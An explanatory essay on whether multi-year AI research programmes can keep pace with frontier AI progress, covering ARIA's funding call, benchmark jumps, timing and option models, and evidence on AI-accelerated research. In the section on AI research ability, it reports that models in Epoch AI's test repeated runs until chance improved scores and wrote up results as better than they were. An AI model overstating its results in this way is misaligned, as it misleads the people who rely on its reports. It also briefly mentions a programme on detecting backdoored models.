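# Whether multi-year research programmes can keep pace with frontier AI progress

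## How multi-year programmes work and how AI progress can overtake them

A multi-year research programme is a set of coordinated projects with a shared aim, a budget and an end date, usually three to five years after the start. Governments, charities and companies set them up for work that is too large or too slow for a single short grant. Organisers write the plan before the work starts, so it depends partly on a guess about what everyone else will have achieved by the time the results arrive.

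In artificial intelligence, that guess goes out of date quickly. Developers release new frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) every few months, and a release can change which problems are still open, which tools a team can buy rather than build, and which systems are worth studying. Outside progress overtakes all or part of a programme when it removes most of the value that the funders hoped the work would add. Funders who worry about this can shorten their grants or loosen their goals, which are different remedies, although people often treat them as the same.

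### From thesis to first result

A programme usually begins with a thesis, a short argument that some result is possible, worth having, and unlikely to appear soon without dedicated money. The funder then publishes a call for proposals, teams apply, reviewers choose among them, and the winners sign grants. A grant may list fixed deliverables, which the team must produce whatever happens in the meantime. Many funders also divide the work into phases and decide at the end of each whether to continue, change or stop the funding.

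All of this takes time, and one programme's documents show how many months it took. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, committed £59 million to seeking mathematical guarantees of safety for AI systems that help run critical infrastructure. The programme had three strands: mathematical tools, machine learning, and applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for the second phase of the machine-learning strand, offered one organisation £18 million to do all of that strand's research.

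ARIA opened the call on 25 June 2025 and gave applicants until 1 October to submit proposals of 30 to 50 pages. It planned to review them in late October, interview a shortlist in November, announce the result in November or December, and sign a contract within four weeks of the announcement. The work would run from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027, with quarterly reports and technical milestones that the team and ARIA would agree on at the start.

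So about six months would pass between the call and the first day of work. The first hand-over between strands came in May 2026 and consisted of signing off requirement documents. ARIA scheduled the full specification of the programme's mathematical language for September 2026, the code that implements it for August or September 2027, and finished products or real pilot deployments for the end of 2027, thirty months after the call. The process had begun before this call, whose technical questions came unchanged from an earlier one under which ARIA had paid a handful of teams to develop full proposals.

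ARIA expected AI to improve during the programme, so it told applicants to establish a baseline for each of their metrics with off-the-shelf tools, then predict how the metric would change over two years, both through their own work and through general improvements in AI, "assuming no slowdown". In effect, this asked them to estimate a result's default arrival, the date at which it would exist without the programme. A team that delivers a result in December 2027 that would otherwise have existed by June 2028 has brought it forward by six months, which may or may not be worth £18 million. But applicants had to make that forecast before doing any of the work, and most of them did not know what the large AI companies were about to release.

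### Length of funding and firmness of goals

How long a programme is funded and how firmly its goals are fixed are separate decisions. An adaptive programme has rules that allow its goals, budgets or teams to change while it runs. A pivot is a deliberate change of goals or methods before the planned end. A programme with a five-year budget can pivot in its second year, and a six-month contract can be rigid.

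Familiar kinds of funding fill all four combinations. The European Union's research programme, Horizon Europe, commonly funds consortia for three or four years against a schedule of deliverables in the grant agreement. ARC Prize, a foundation that builds reasoning tests for AI, runs an annual contest with fixed target scores and pays after the results are in. The 2026 contest ran from 25 March to a submission deadline of 2 November. MATS, a fellowship in AI safety research that lasts about three months, lets fellows work out a project with a mentor and change it as they go.

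| | Fixed goals | Adaptive goals |
|---|---|---|
| **Short funding** (about a year or less) | ARC Prize 2026: seven months, set target scores | MATS: about three months, project open to change |
| **Long funding** (about three years or more) | A Horizon Europe consortium grant with scheduled deliverables | ARIA's Safeguarded AI: several years, with room to redirect or drop a strand |

Real programmes can be fixed in some respects and flexible in others. ARIA's call set firm hand-over dates between strands, but it also encouraged applicants to list many research directions, "knowing that you will want to drop most of them". A funder can keep the overall aim steady and leave the methods open, yet still require a particular piece of software by a set date. When a programme is described as flexible, it helps to ask which of its aim, methods, deliverables and dates can change, and who has the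 authority to change them.

### How fast the scores move

Three benchmarks, or standard tests, give an idea of the pace that a plan has to survive.

| Benchmark | Earlier best score | Later score | Test setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games) | Under 1%, March 2026 | 70.3% and 100%, GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% on the standard setup, 100% with an adapter for OpenAI's models |
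| Remote Labor Index (paid freelance projects) | 2.5%, October 2025 | 41.3%, Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Later score at high effort; agent software and budgets had changed since 2025 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | About 5%, July 2025 | 98%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Later score on a revised set of problems |

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games that come without instructions or a stated goal, so players have to work out what to do by trial and error. Scores depend on how many actions an agent needs compared with people playing the same game for the first time, so an agent that finishes a game inefficiently scores below 100%. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI at the launch in March. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.51%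 for frontier AI at launch and 7.78% for the best verified result in July, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Scores then rose sharply. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% in September on the standard harness, and 99.9% with what the foundation calls a provider adapter. A harness is the software that passes a model the state of the game during a test and stores its notes. The standard harness treats every company's model alike and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported on 18 November that the next version had a perfect score. It achieved this with the adapter, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The same model got 70.3% on the standard harness,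 where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%.

A programme manager who watches only for new model releases could miss the event that makes a project redundant, because it may come from better software around a model that is already available. In July, before GPT-6 was public, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how GPT-5.6 Sol improved once the software retained its reasoning and condensed its history. Zeng and colleagues went further with a harness that had models write each game's rules as a small program, check the program against what happened, and plan inside it. Their harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the benchmark's public games from 13.33% to 95.35% without any change to the model.

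The test's designers also misjudged this, expecting AI systems to need far more actions than people even when they solved a game. Six months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra with the adapter used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, as ARC Prize acknowledged.

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI assembled 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project. An agent's score is the share of projects for which human judges think a reasonable client would accept its work. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% by July 2026, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press. Unlike the earlier agents, the July agents worked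 with a second agent that inspected each piece of work as a harsh client would and sent it back for repair. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 a project, against $50 for the other models. Some of the gain up to July therefore came from the second agent and the budget rather than the model. The November figure of 41.3% comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

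OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the 98% score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the top tier of a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) gives the starting point of about 5%. Epoch revised the problems between the two scores, so they are not strictly comparable, but no plausible revision accounts for a difference of that size.

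These numbers don't measure the speed of a whole field. Designers build benchmarks out of tasks that current models fail, so scores start near zero and can only rise. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed mechanics and definite endings, which few research problems have. Models with high scores can also be unreliable. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its capabilities index. Researchers in a marine biology programme could work through all of 2026 and notice little change from AI progress.

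ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from under 1% to 100% in eight months, while ARIA's calendar allowed more than ten months between the call and the first hand-over of documents. This comparison shows only that a target can look far out of reach when a funder publishes a call and be met before the winning team has any results.

### Four ways to lose the value of a programme

A reached target is only one of the things that can go wrong. There are at least four, and they do different damage.

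- General models supply the tool that the programme was going to build. ARIA abandoned the £18 million competition described above before any team had started, because, as ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains, it had come to expect many of the same capabilities "by default".
- Somebody reaches the target, or the target stops mattering. The winning score in ARC Prize's contest on its older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and Faisal reports that the foundation is already developing ARC-AGI-4.
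- Newer systems replace the ones under study. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on detecting hidden backdoors in AI models, began with image classifiers and later had to take on large language models.
- An assumption about how others will act fails. US export controls cut short the July test of Claude Fable 5 on the Remote Labor Index after 218 of the 240 projects, as 新智元 reported.

If a general model now does the job of a planned tool, it usually makes sense to stop building the tool and spend the money on what the model still cannot do. A team that studied AI systems no longer in use is often better placed, because it may be able to rerun its methods on newer ones. It then loses months of work rather than the whole programme, unless the methods depended on some peculiarity of the old systems. When a programme's target has already been reached, less of the work can be saved. ARC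 Prize copes by treating each test as temporary and preparing the next one, which suits a maker of tests but would be an odd way to run a programme to verify power grid software, for example.

Failed assumptions about other people are a separate problem, because a better forecast of AI capabilities would not have prevented them. The export-control case was mild because the 22 missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty, and Fable 5 would still have led with 14.6% if it had failed all of them. A five-year programme that depends throughout on access to one company's model takes the same risk with much more at stake.

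### The argument for committing anyway

None of this settles the matter in favour of short grants, because there is an old and respectable four-part argument for patience.

Programmes need multi-year funding first of all to hire, because skilled people rarely leave secure jobs for a contract that might end at the next model release. ARIA wanted the winning team to bring evidence of conditional commitments from future staff, and a plan for recruiting a full-time chief executive if it lacked one. Infrastructure also needs long-term funding, and it costs more. The winner would have to host the work in a British non-profit with a strong board and very high security, and six months of funding would not be enough to build such an institution. The winner would also have to find at least £3.6 million from other sources.

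Some experiments also take a long time, and some steps have to wait for others. ARIA's programmers could not start implementing the mathematical language until a separate team had delivered the specification, and the schedule then gave them about a year. Defenders of long grants also think this funding lets researchers fail early and carry on. A team that faces renewal after twelve months will tend to choose a question that produces presentable results within nine months.

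All four are plausible, but they are claims about what would have happened under different funding terms, so they need evidence. If long funding works through hiring, teams on long grants should attract and keep people whom similar teams on short grants lose. If it works by making failure tolerable, teams on long grants should have worse early results and some much better later ones. The two kinds of team are hard to compare because funders tend to give long grants and research freedom together, and to give both to people who were already doing well. The usual example is the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity that backs biomedical researchers for years and gives them wide latitude over what they study.

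The argument for long-term funding does not by itself justify fixed deliverables, although its defenders sometimes want it to. Staff, computers and a secure building keep much of their value when a programme's goal changes, provided that the rules allow the change. However, an organisation that has hired forty people for one purpose is under pressure to keep believing in it. Long-term commitment is probably less useful than it was where the slow part of the research was writing code, which AI now does quickly. It is about as useful as ever where the slow part is waiting for cells to grow or for patients to recover.

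## Models of when to start, wait or commit

When tools keep getting faster, a team that starts a long job later can finish it earlier. In a half-joking paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) worked out when this happens for a researcher with a fixed budget who can buy one computer, now or later, and run one very long calculation on it. The same reasoning applies to any work that speeds up at a steady percentage rate, which may now include a good deal of research done with AI.

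### The waiting calculation

Suppose a job would take T months at today's speed, and the speed of work grows by a factor of e (about 2.72) every c months. This critical timescale, c, equals the doubling time divided by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. Gottbrath and colleagues used Moore's law, under which the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, so their c was 26 months.

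A researcher who waits s months gets a machine exp(s/c) times as fast as today's, and the job then takes T·exp(−s/c) months. Counting from today:

finishing time = s + T·exp(−s/c)

Each extra month of waiting adds a month to the first term and takes something off the second. If the job is long, the saving is more than a month at first and then shrinks. The best time to stop waiting is when one more month saves exactly one month, which happens when (T/c)·exp(−s/c) = 1. Solving for s gives:

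best wait = c·ln(T/c)

earliest finish = c·(1 + ln(T/c))

Waiting helps only if T is greater than c. Under Moore's law c is 26 months, so it is best to start any shorter calculation at once. A longer calculation, started after the best wait, always takes exactly c months to run, however large it is. Gottbrath and colleagues gave the example of a calculation that would take 41.2 months on current hardware. A researcher who waits a year, then buys a computer and runs the calculation for 26 months, finishes about three months ahead of a colleague who started immediately.

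Frenkel (2012), in *Simulations*, reached the same result by imagining a race between two research groups, and concluded that nobody should buy a computer for a calculation that will take several years. The argument assumes that a group never upgrades its machine, which Frenkel called "somewhat unrealistic".

### A five-year job under different rules

That condition matters a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that the speed of some kind of research doubles every 12 months, so that c is 17.3 months, and that a programme contains 60 months of work at today's speed.

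| Plan | Month in which the work is finished |
|---|---|
| Start today and never change tools | 60.0 |
| Wait 21.5 months, then start and never change tools | 38.8 |
| Start today and change tools once, after 20.6 months | 32.6 |
| Start today and change tools every 12 months | 30.0 |
| Start today and upgrade continuously | 25.9 |

With yearly upgrades, the team does 12 months' worth of work in the first year and 24 in the second, when its tools are twice as fast. The remaining 24 take half a year at four times the original speed. With continuous upgrades, the work done by month t is c·(exp(t/c) − 1), and setting this equal to T gives a finishing time of c·ln(1 + T/c).

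The delay comes from keeping the same tools, not from starting early. If two teams start on the same day, and one keeps its original tools while the other always has the latest, they finish 34 months apart. The team with the original tools could finish 21 months sooner by waiting to start, or 27 months sooner by changing tools once at the right time. Waiting only delays a team that can upgrade freely. If it waited 21.5 months and then upgraded continuously, it would finish in month 33.5 instead of month 25.9.

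Waiting is still cheaper, because the team that waits draws salaries for only 17.3 months, against 25.9 for the team that starts today and keeps upgrading. A funder who cares more about cost than about the completion date might reasonably prefer to wait.

For a research programme, "tools" has to include the methods and software that the grant agreement prescribes. A programme gets locked into its tools by a list of deliverables that names the technique for each one, or by a large purchase of specialised equipment in the first year, rather than by having a five-year budget.

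### Slow steps and the cost of switching

Two complications could spoil this result. One is that some research doesn't get faster. Suppose 24 of the 60 months go on growing cells or following patients, and only the work in the other 36 speeds up as before. If the team can do the slow part first and upgrade continuously through the rest, it finishes in month 31.2. If the slow part has to come last, for example because the team must design a drug before testing it, the team finishes in month 43.5.

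Waiting helps much less in this case. A team that waits before doing anything, and then commits, can finish in month 54 at the earliest. A team that starts the slow part today and buys its tools in month 24 finishes in month 33, because it does the slow work while it waits to buy the tools. Programmes with long experiments therefore have a strong reason to start them early and to put off choosing their analysis software.

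The other complication is that changing tools takes time. If each change stops all other work for k months, a team that upgrades yearly finishes after 30 + 1.5k months, and one that upgrades once finishes after 32.6 + k months. Either way, the team finishes sooner than if it had waited and locked in, unless k is about six months or more. Swapping one language model for another inside research software normally takes far less than that, although a team may have to rerun its earlier comparisons. New safety approvals for a medical device could easily take longer. In the worst case, changing tools means starting over, and teams that started early then finish at the same time as those that waited, but have spent more money.

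Smooth growth is a simplification. Frenkel remarked that a scientist in the 1960s could have predicted quite accurately how large a system computers could simulate fifty years later, but not the new algorithms, some of which brought bigger gains than the hardware did and made new kinds of calculation possible. A team can schedule upgrades to faster versions of its current tools, but it can only leave room in its plans for methods that don't exist yet.

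### The lead over default arrival

Finishing sooner is worth little if somebody else would have produced the result anyway. Let F be the date on which a programme finishes and A the default arrival. If each month of earlier access is worth v, then:

value = v × (A − F) if F comes before A, and zero otherwise

with the programme's cost still to subtract. With a default arrival in month 36, the five plans in the table look very different. The team that locks in today and the one that waits both deliver nothing of value. Yearly upgrades give a lead of six months, and continuous upgrades about ten.

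Default arrival also moves earlier, because outsiders use the same tools. Suppose that at today's speed the programme would take 60 months and everyone else together would take 120. A funder who assumed constant speed would expect a five-year lead. If both sides upgrade continuously and speed doubles every 12 months, the outsiders finish in month 35.9 and the lead shrinks to ten months. A bigger job would barely increase the lead, because a team that works twice as fast as everyone else combined can never get more than one doubling time ahead, which here is 12 months.

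Getting a result ten months sooner can still be worth paying for if, for example, it is a defence against an attack that others are preparing. The formula may leave out some of a result's value. If the result would otherwise arrive inside a company that keeps the method secret, the company's version only partly replaces a public one. A programme also trains people and collects data that nobody else would have. A funder who relies on these benefits should name them at the start, because it is easy to use them afterwards to justify a programme that others have overtaken.

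Nobody knows A in advance, and this uncertainty helps the programme somewhat. If a team will finish in month 30 and the default arrival is certain to be month 30 too, the work is worthless. If the default arrival is equally likely to be month 18 or month 42, the average is the same but the expected lead is six months, because the team finishes either twelve months early or twelve months late, and finishing twelve months late is no worse than finishing one month late. When ARIA cancelled its funding call, it was in effect revising its estimate of A.

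### The odds of reaching the end

Another simple model treats disruption as a random event with a constant rate of h per year. A programme's chance of getting through t years without disruption is then exp(−h·t). At a rate of 0.3 a year, 41% of programmes avoid disruption for three years and 22% for five.

These figures assume that one disruption destroys a programme's entire value. If the programme can pivot and save half of its remaining value after each disruption, it keeps on average exp(−h·t/2) of its original value.

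| Disruptions per year | Chance of surviving three years | Chance of surviving five years | Average value kept after five years if each disruption costs half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 74% | 61% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 41% | 22% | 47% |
| 0.6 | 17% | 5% | 22% |

In this model, halving the damage from each disruption protects the same share of a programme's value as halving its length. This is probably the clearest argument for treating length and firmness as separate choices. A funder worried about a five-year plan can get the same protection by cutting it to two and a half years or by writing rules that let the team rescue half of the work.

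The rate is very hard to estimate, and 0.3 is only an illustration. Disruptions also cluster, since one model release can upset many programmes in the same week. If AI research is speeding up, the rate should rise over a programme's life, making the later years of a long plan riskier than the table shows.

### Ord on early and late work

None of these models distinguishes between kinds of work. The philosopher Toby Ord did so in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), an essay about threats to the survival or long-term future of humanity. He listed one reason to do work later and four to do it sooner.

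- Nearsightedness favours delay. People see distant problems poorly, so early work may go to the wrong problem, or to something that mainstream researchers "would have done anyway".
- Course setting favours an early start, because a group that is heading the wrong way gains more from turning sooner.
- Self-improvement, such as training people or making an organisation run better, pays off over all the years that follow.
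- Growth means using labour now to get more labour later, by raising money or recruiting others.
- Serial depth is the number of stages that must follow one another, as the floors of a skyscraper do. Adding people at the end can't make up for starting too late.

Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that work on growth or direction might have ten times its later value. He offered these as order-of-magnitude guesses. They also depended on human-level AI being far off. Surveys at the time put it 25 to 35 years away, so there seemed to be time to wait a decade and understand the problem better first.

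Ord was least sure about serial depth, the extent to which work must be done in sequence, and noted that examples from business suggested a time scale of a couple of years at most. Two years hardly mattered over a thirty-year horizon, but they are a large part of the time available to anyone who expects drastic change by 2030, so serial depth seems harder to set aside now. The advice on flexible resources has aged better. According to Ord, money, skills and influence are least affected by nearsightedness about the future because people can apply them to whatever turns out to matter.

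By 2026, the question had become whether long projects still made sense at all. Ord argued in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that nobody should plan around a single date for transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the pace of scientific progress. Ord's median was 2038, with an 80% range of three to 100 years away. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord still gave 2038 but would not rule out transformative AI within the next nine months.

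A range that wide supports both hedging against early arrival and keeping some projects that take five years or more, such as founding a field or finishing a doctorate. Hedging means giving early arrival more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. Ord's example of a long project was a book, which takes about five years from planning to having influence. Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the book kept 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Ord guessed that people whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stay with it about half the time, because the best option is often several times better than the second best.

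The 80% is sensitive to the forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster whom Ord cites, had a median of 2030 for AI as good as the top human experts at almost all mental work. On that forecast, the same book would keep a little less than half of its value. The example also understates the risk that a research funder should assume for long projects. A one-in-five chance over five years is equivalent to a disruption rate of about 0.045 a year, which is low because Ord counted only events that transform the world. A much smaller event can ruin a plan to build one particular piece of software.

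### Keeping choices open

In finance, an option is a right to buy or sell something later, with no duty to do so. Economists use the term "real option" for a similar right to delay, expand, redirect or stop a practical investment. The argument for such rights is that a later decision can use information that wasn't available at the start.

A made-up programme shows how much this can be worth. It costs £2 million in the first year and £8 million after that. There is an even chance that outside progress will overtake it, and everyone will learn during the first year whether that will happen. The result is worth £16 million if the programme is not overtaken, and nothing if it is.

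A funder who commits the whole £10 million at the start expects to get back £8 million, a loss of £2 million. A funder who can stop after the first year spends £2 million in that year and the other £8 million only in the good case, for an expected gain of £2 million. The right to stop is worth £4 million, which is enough to make the programme worth funding. If the funder could also redirect the £8 million in the bad case to other work worth £11 million, the expected gain would rise to £3.5 million.

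The funder could also wait a year and then decide whether to spend the whole £10 million. If the delay cost nothing, the expected gain would be £3 million, more than from starting in phases with only a right to stop. If a year's delay reduces the value of the result by more than £2 million, starting in phases is better. This agrees with the waiting calculation, in which an early start does well as long as the team can change course.

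An option to stop can fail in practice if the news arrives after the decision date or the funder finds it too embarrassing to stop. The threat of cancellation can also drive away good staff or make them more expensive to hire. The phased programme has an expected cost of £6 million, so a rise of one third in its costs would wipe out its advantage over doing nothing. That is a large rise, but the numbers are invented, and a smaller rise would be enough if the funder had a more limited right to stop.

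### How fast is research speeding up?

To use these models, a planner needs an estimate of c for the work in question. Self-reports are one rough source. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a survey in which respondents estimated how much AI tools multiplied the value of their work. They estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The growth from 1.3 to 2 in a year implies a doubling time of 19 months, and the forecast growth from 2 to 2.5 implies 37 months.

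| Doubling time for the speed of work | Best wait before a 60-month job | Finish after that wait, locked in | Finish if started today and upgraded continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months (assumed earlier) | 21.5 months | month 38.8 | month 25.9 |
| 19 months (survey, 2025 to 2026) | 21.4 months | month 49.2 | month 32.0 |
| 37 months (survey forecast) | 5.9 months | month 59.7 | month 40.3 |

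At the slowest of these rates, waiting saves about ten days on a five-year job, while upgrading saves a year and a half. Whether to wait or start depends on the growth rate, but upgrading beats waiting in every row.

Self-reports deserve some distrust. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) revisited its finding that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed experienced software developers down, though later tools seem to have sped them up. Benchmarks are no better as a source for c. METR's best-known chart tracks the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long they take people, and that length was doubling every four months. A model that can handle longer tasks doesn't speed up a whole research project to the same degree, so a planner who put four months into the formula would wrongly conclude that a team could finish a 60-month job in 14 months.

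Anthropic's researchers were producing eight times as much code as before, but METR (2026) explained in a July note why their total output would have risen by less. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, then in a standard economic model total output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8, because the other half of the job limits the gain.

### What AI still does badly in research

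Two experiments in 2026 investigated what is in that other half. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch chose two models that had never seen the paper on this method, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and gave each 3,000 hours on graphics processors and no internet access.

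Neither model came close to matching the human method. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% once Epoch allowed for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had evidently learned about the human method from their training data, but they still didn't match it. Carrying out a known idea was therefore part of the difficulty, as was coming up with a new one.

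In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a different design, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8, one to each agent, and asked the original authors to review the papers the agents produced. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, extra computing credits, and open access to the web. The agents did all of the engineering without help. The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of two and one out of six.

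The logs show that the agents lacked persistence. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, never changed approach after that, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats and carried on. A repeat on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

This evidence is thin, covering only three research questions. The reviewers in the shadow evaluation knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach. Newer models have also come out since both experiments. Still, later results are similar. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included a task in which models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful,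 according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

This suggests that a programme should plan for slow progress in choosing a question, noticing that an approach has failed, and deciding what to try next. Implementation is the step most likely to take less effort before the programme ends, so a plan that fixes the questions at the start and spends five years on implementation commits its time to the wrong step.

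### What the laboratories see from inside

The best evidence of a real speed-up comes from Anthropic, although much of it is secret. METR staff spent eleven weeks inside the company for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times.

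Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much on trust. A doubling in about a year fits the worked example's 12-month assumption, but one doubling doesn't establish a trend.

Slow steps may also limit how much AI accelerates research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work to double the company's overall progress. Part of that progress comes from more computing power, so better algorithms would have to arrive two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimated about ten times. If that is right, a tenfold speed-up in labour only doubles overall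 progress, even at a company with far more computing power than any grant could pay for.

Google DeepMind also credits AI with some of its pace. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the self-improvement runs by itself.

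A busy launch schedule is weaker evidence than METR's measurements, because a developer can release four variants quickly without improving its models quickly. AI could also be doing a large share of the work while the rate of progress stays steady, if each gain takes more work than the last.

Any gap between AI companies and everyone else matters for default arrival. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the point that these companies have more powerful models internally than the ones they sell, and can run them with far more computing power than outsiders can. Suppose the companies' speed doubles every 12 months and a publicly funded team's every 19. In the earlier example, where the companies have twice as much work to do as the team, the team's lead falls from ten months to four.

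### Forecasts that disagree by more than a decade

On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average estimate of the time left until artificial general intelligence fell from about 50 years to about five over a five-year period, as Ord noted in March 2026. Individual forecasters still differ widely. Ord gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's median forecast as 2032 for AI that can learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar work.

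Ord's example of a long forecast came from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. The two medians describe slightly different events, and a median doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. Ord compared the full forecasts that Erdil, Kokotajlo and Cotra had made in 2023 and found that they overlapped a good deal. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast later, and Erdil has moved his earlier.

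Any such forecast depends partly on whether AI's success in mathematics will carry over to work where nobody can check an answer quickly. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a proof is either right or wrong. The rejected papers in the shadow evaluations are evidence for the later date, but the acceleration at Anthropic fits the earlier one better. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own staff had not predicted that acceleration.

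A five-year programme that starts in January 2027 will end in December 2031. Patel's median is 2032, and Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work is about thirteen years after the programme ends. A funder can't use either date to predict when a particular deliverable will lose its value, because that can happen as soon as one system can do the job of the team producing it.

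## Experiments and comparisons of funding terms

A funder who cannot predict when a deliverable will lose its value can still choose its funding terms. Economists have compared such terms in biomedical research, start-ups and laboratory experiments. The best-known comparison is the hardest to interpret because its two funders differed in several ways.

### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

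*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) investigator programme with the R01, the standard grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. HHMI and NIH support much the same kind of scientist, but on very different terms.

| | HHMI investigator | NIH R01 grant |
|---|---|---|
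| Length | Usually five years, typically renewed at least once | Typically three to five years |
| What the money supports | A scientist, who may change direction | A project with defined deliverables |
| First renewal | Lenient | As strict as any later one |
| After a failed renewal | Two more years of support while the scientist looks for other money | Support stops |
| Feedback | Detailed, from leading scientists | Comments on applications, of uneven quality |

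HHMI picks scientists who already excel, so simply comparing them with other scientists would overstate the benefit of its funding. The 73 investigators in the study, whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, had already published an average of 8.5 papers each in the top 1% by citations. The comparison group, 393 winners of early-career prizes who still needed NIH grants to run their laboratories, averaged 3.7.

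Azoulay and colleagues therefore estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from their earlier record. They dropped 49 people who had no comparable scientist in the other group, and gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI investigators. Then they compared how much each scientist's output changed after the appointment date.

By this method, an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers by 39%, the number in the top 5% by citations by 55%, and the number in the top 1% by 97%. The 97% figure depends heavily on the method. A simple before-and-after comparison gives 44%, and a comparison that ignores how HHMI selects people gives 162%.

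HHMI investigators also failed more often, publishing 35% more papers that did worse in citations than anything they had written before their appointment. Keyword overlap between their earlier and later papers was about 10% lower than for the prize winners, which suggests that they moved into new subjects. The two groups published at about the same rate for three years after the appointment, and the gap opened only in the fourth or fifth year.

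HHMI's selection panel may have been good at spotting scientists who were about to branch out, and the investigators' output was already unusually high just before their appointment. They also had more money than scientists on NIH grants and published no more papers per dollar.

Even if HHMI's terms did cause the difference, the study can't separate the length of the funding from the freedom that came with it. HHMI funded scientists for longer, but it also let them drop projects that weren't working and forgave a poor first term. HHMI made appointments of three, five and seven years, but the length followed academic rank, so comparing them wouldn't isolate the effect of length. The gap in length has since narrowed in relative terms. R01 grants now run for about five years and HHMI appointments for seven, according to a review of the evidence on the blog Nintil, so a repeat of the study today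 would test freedom more than length.

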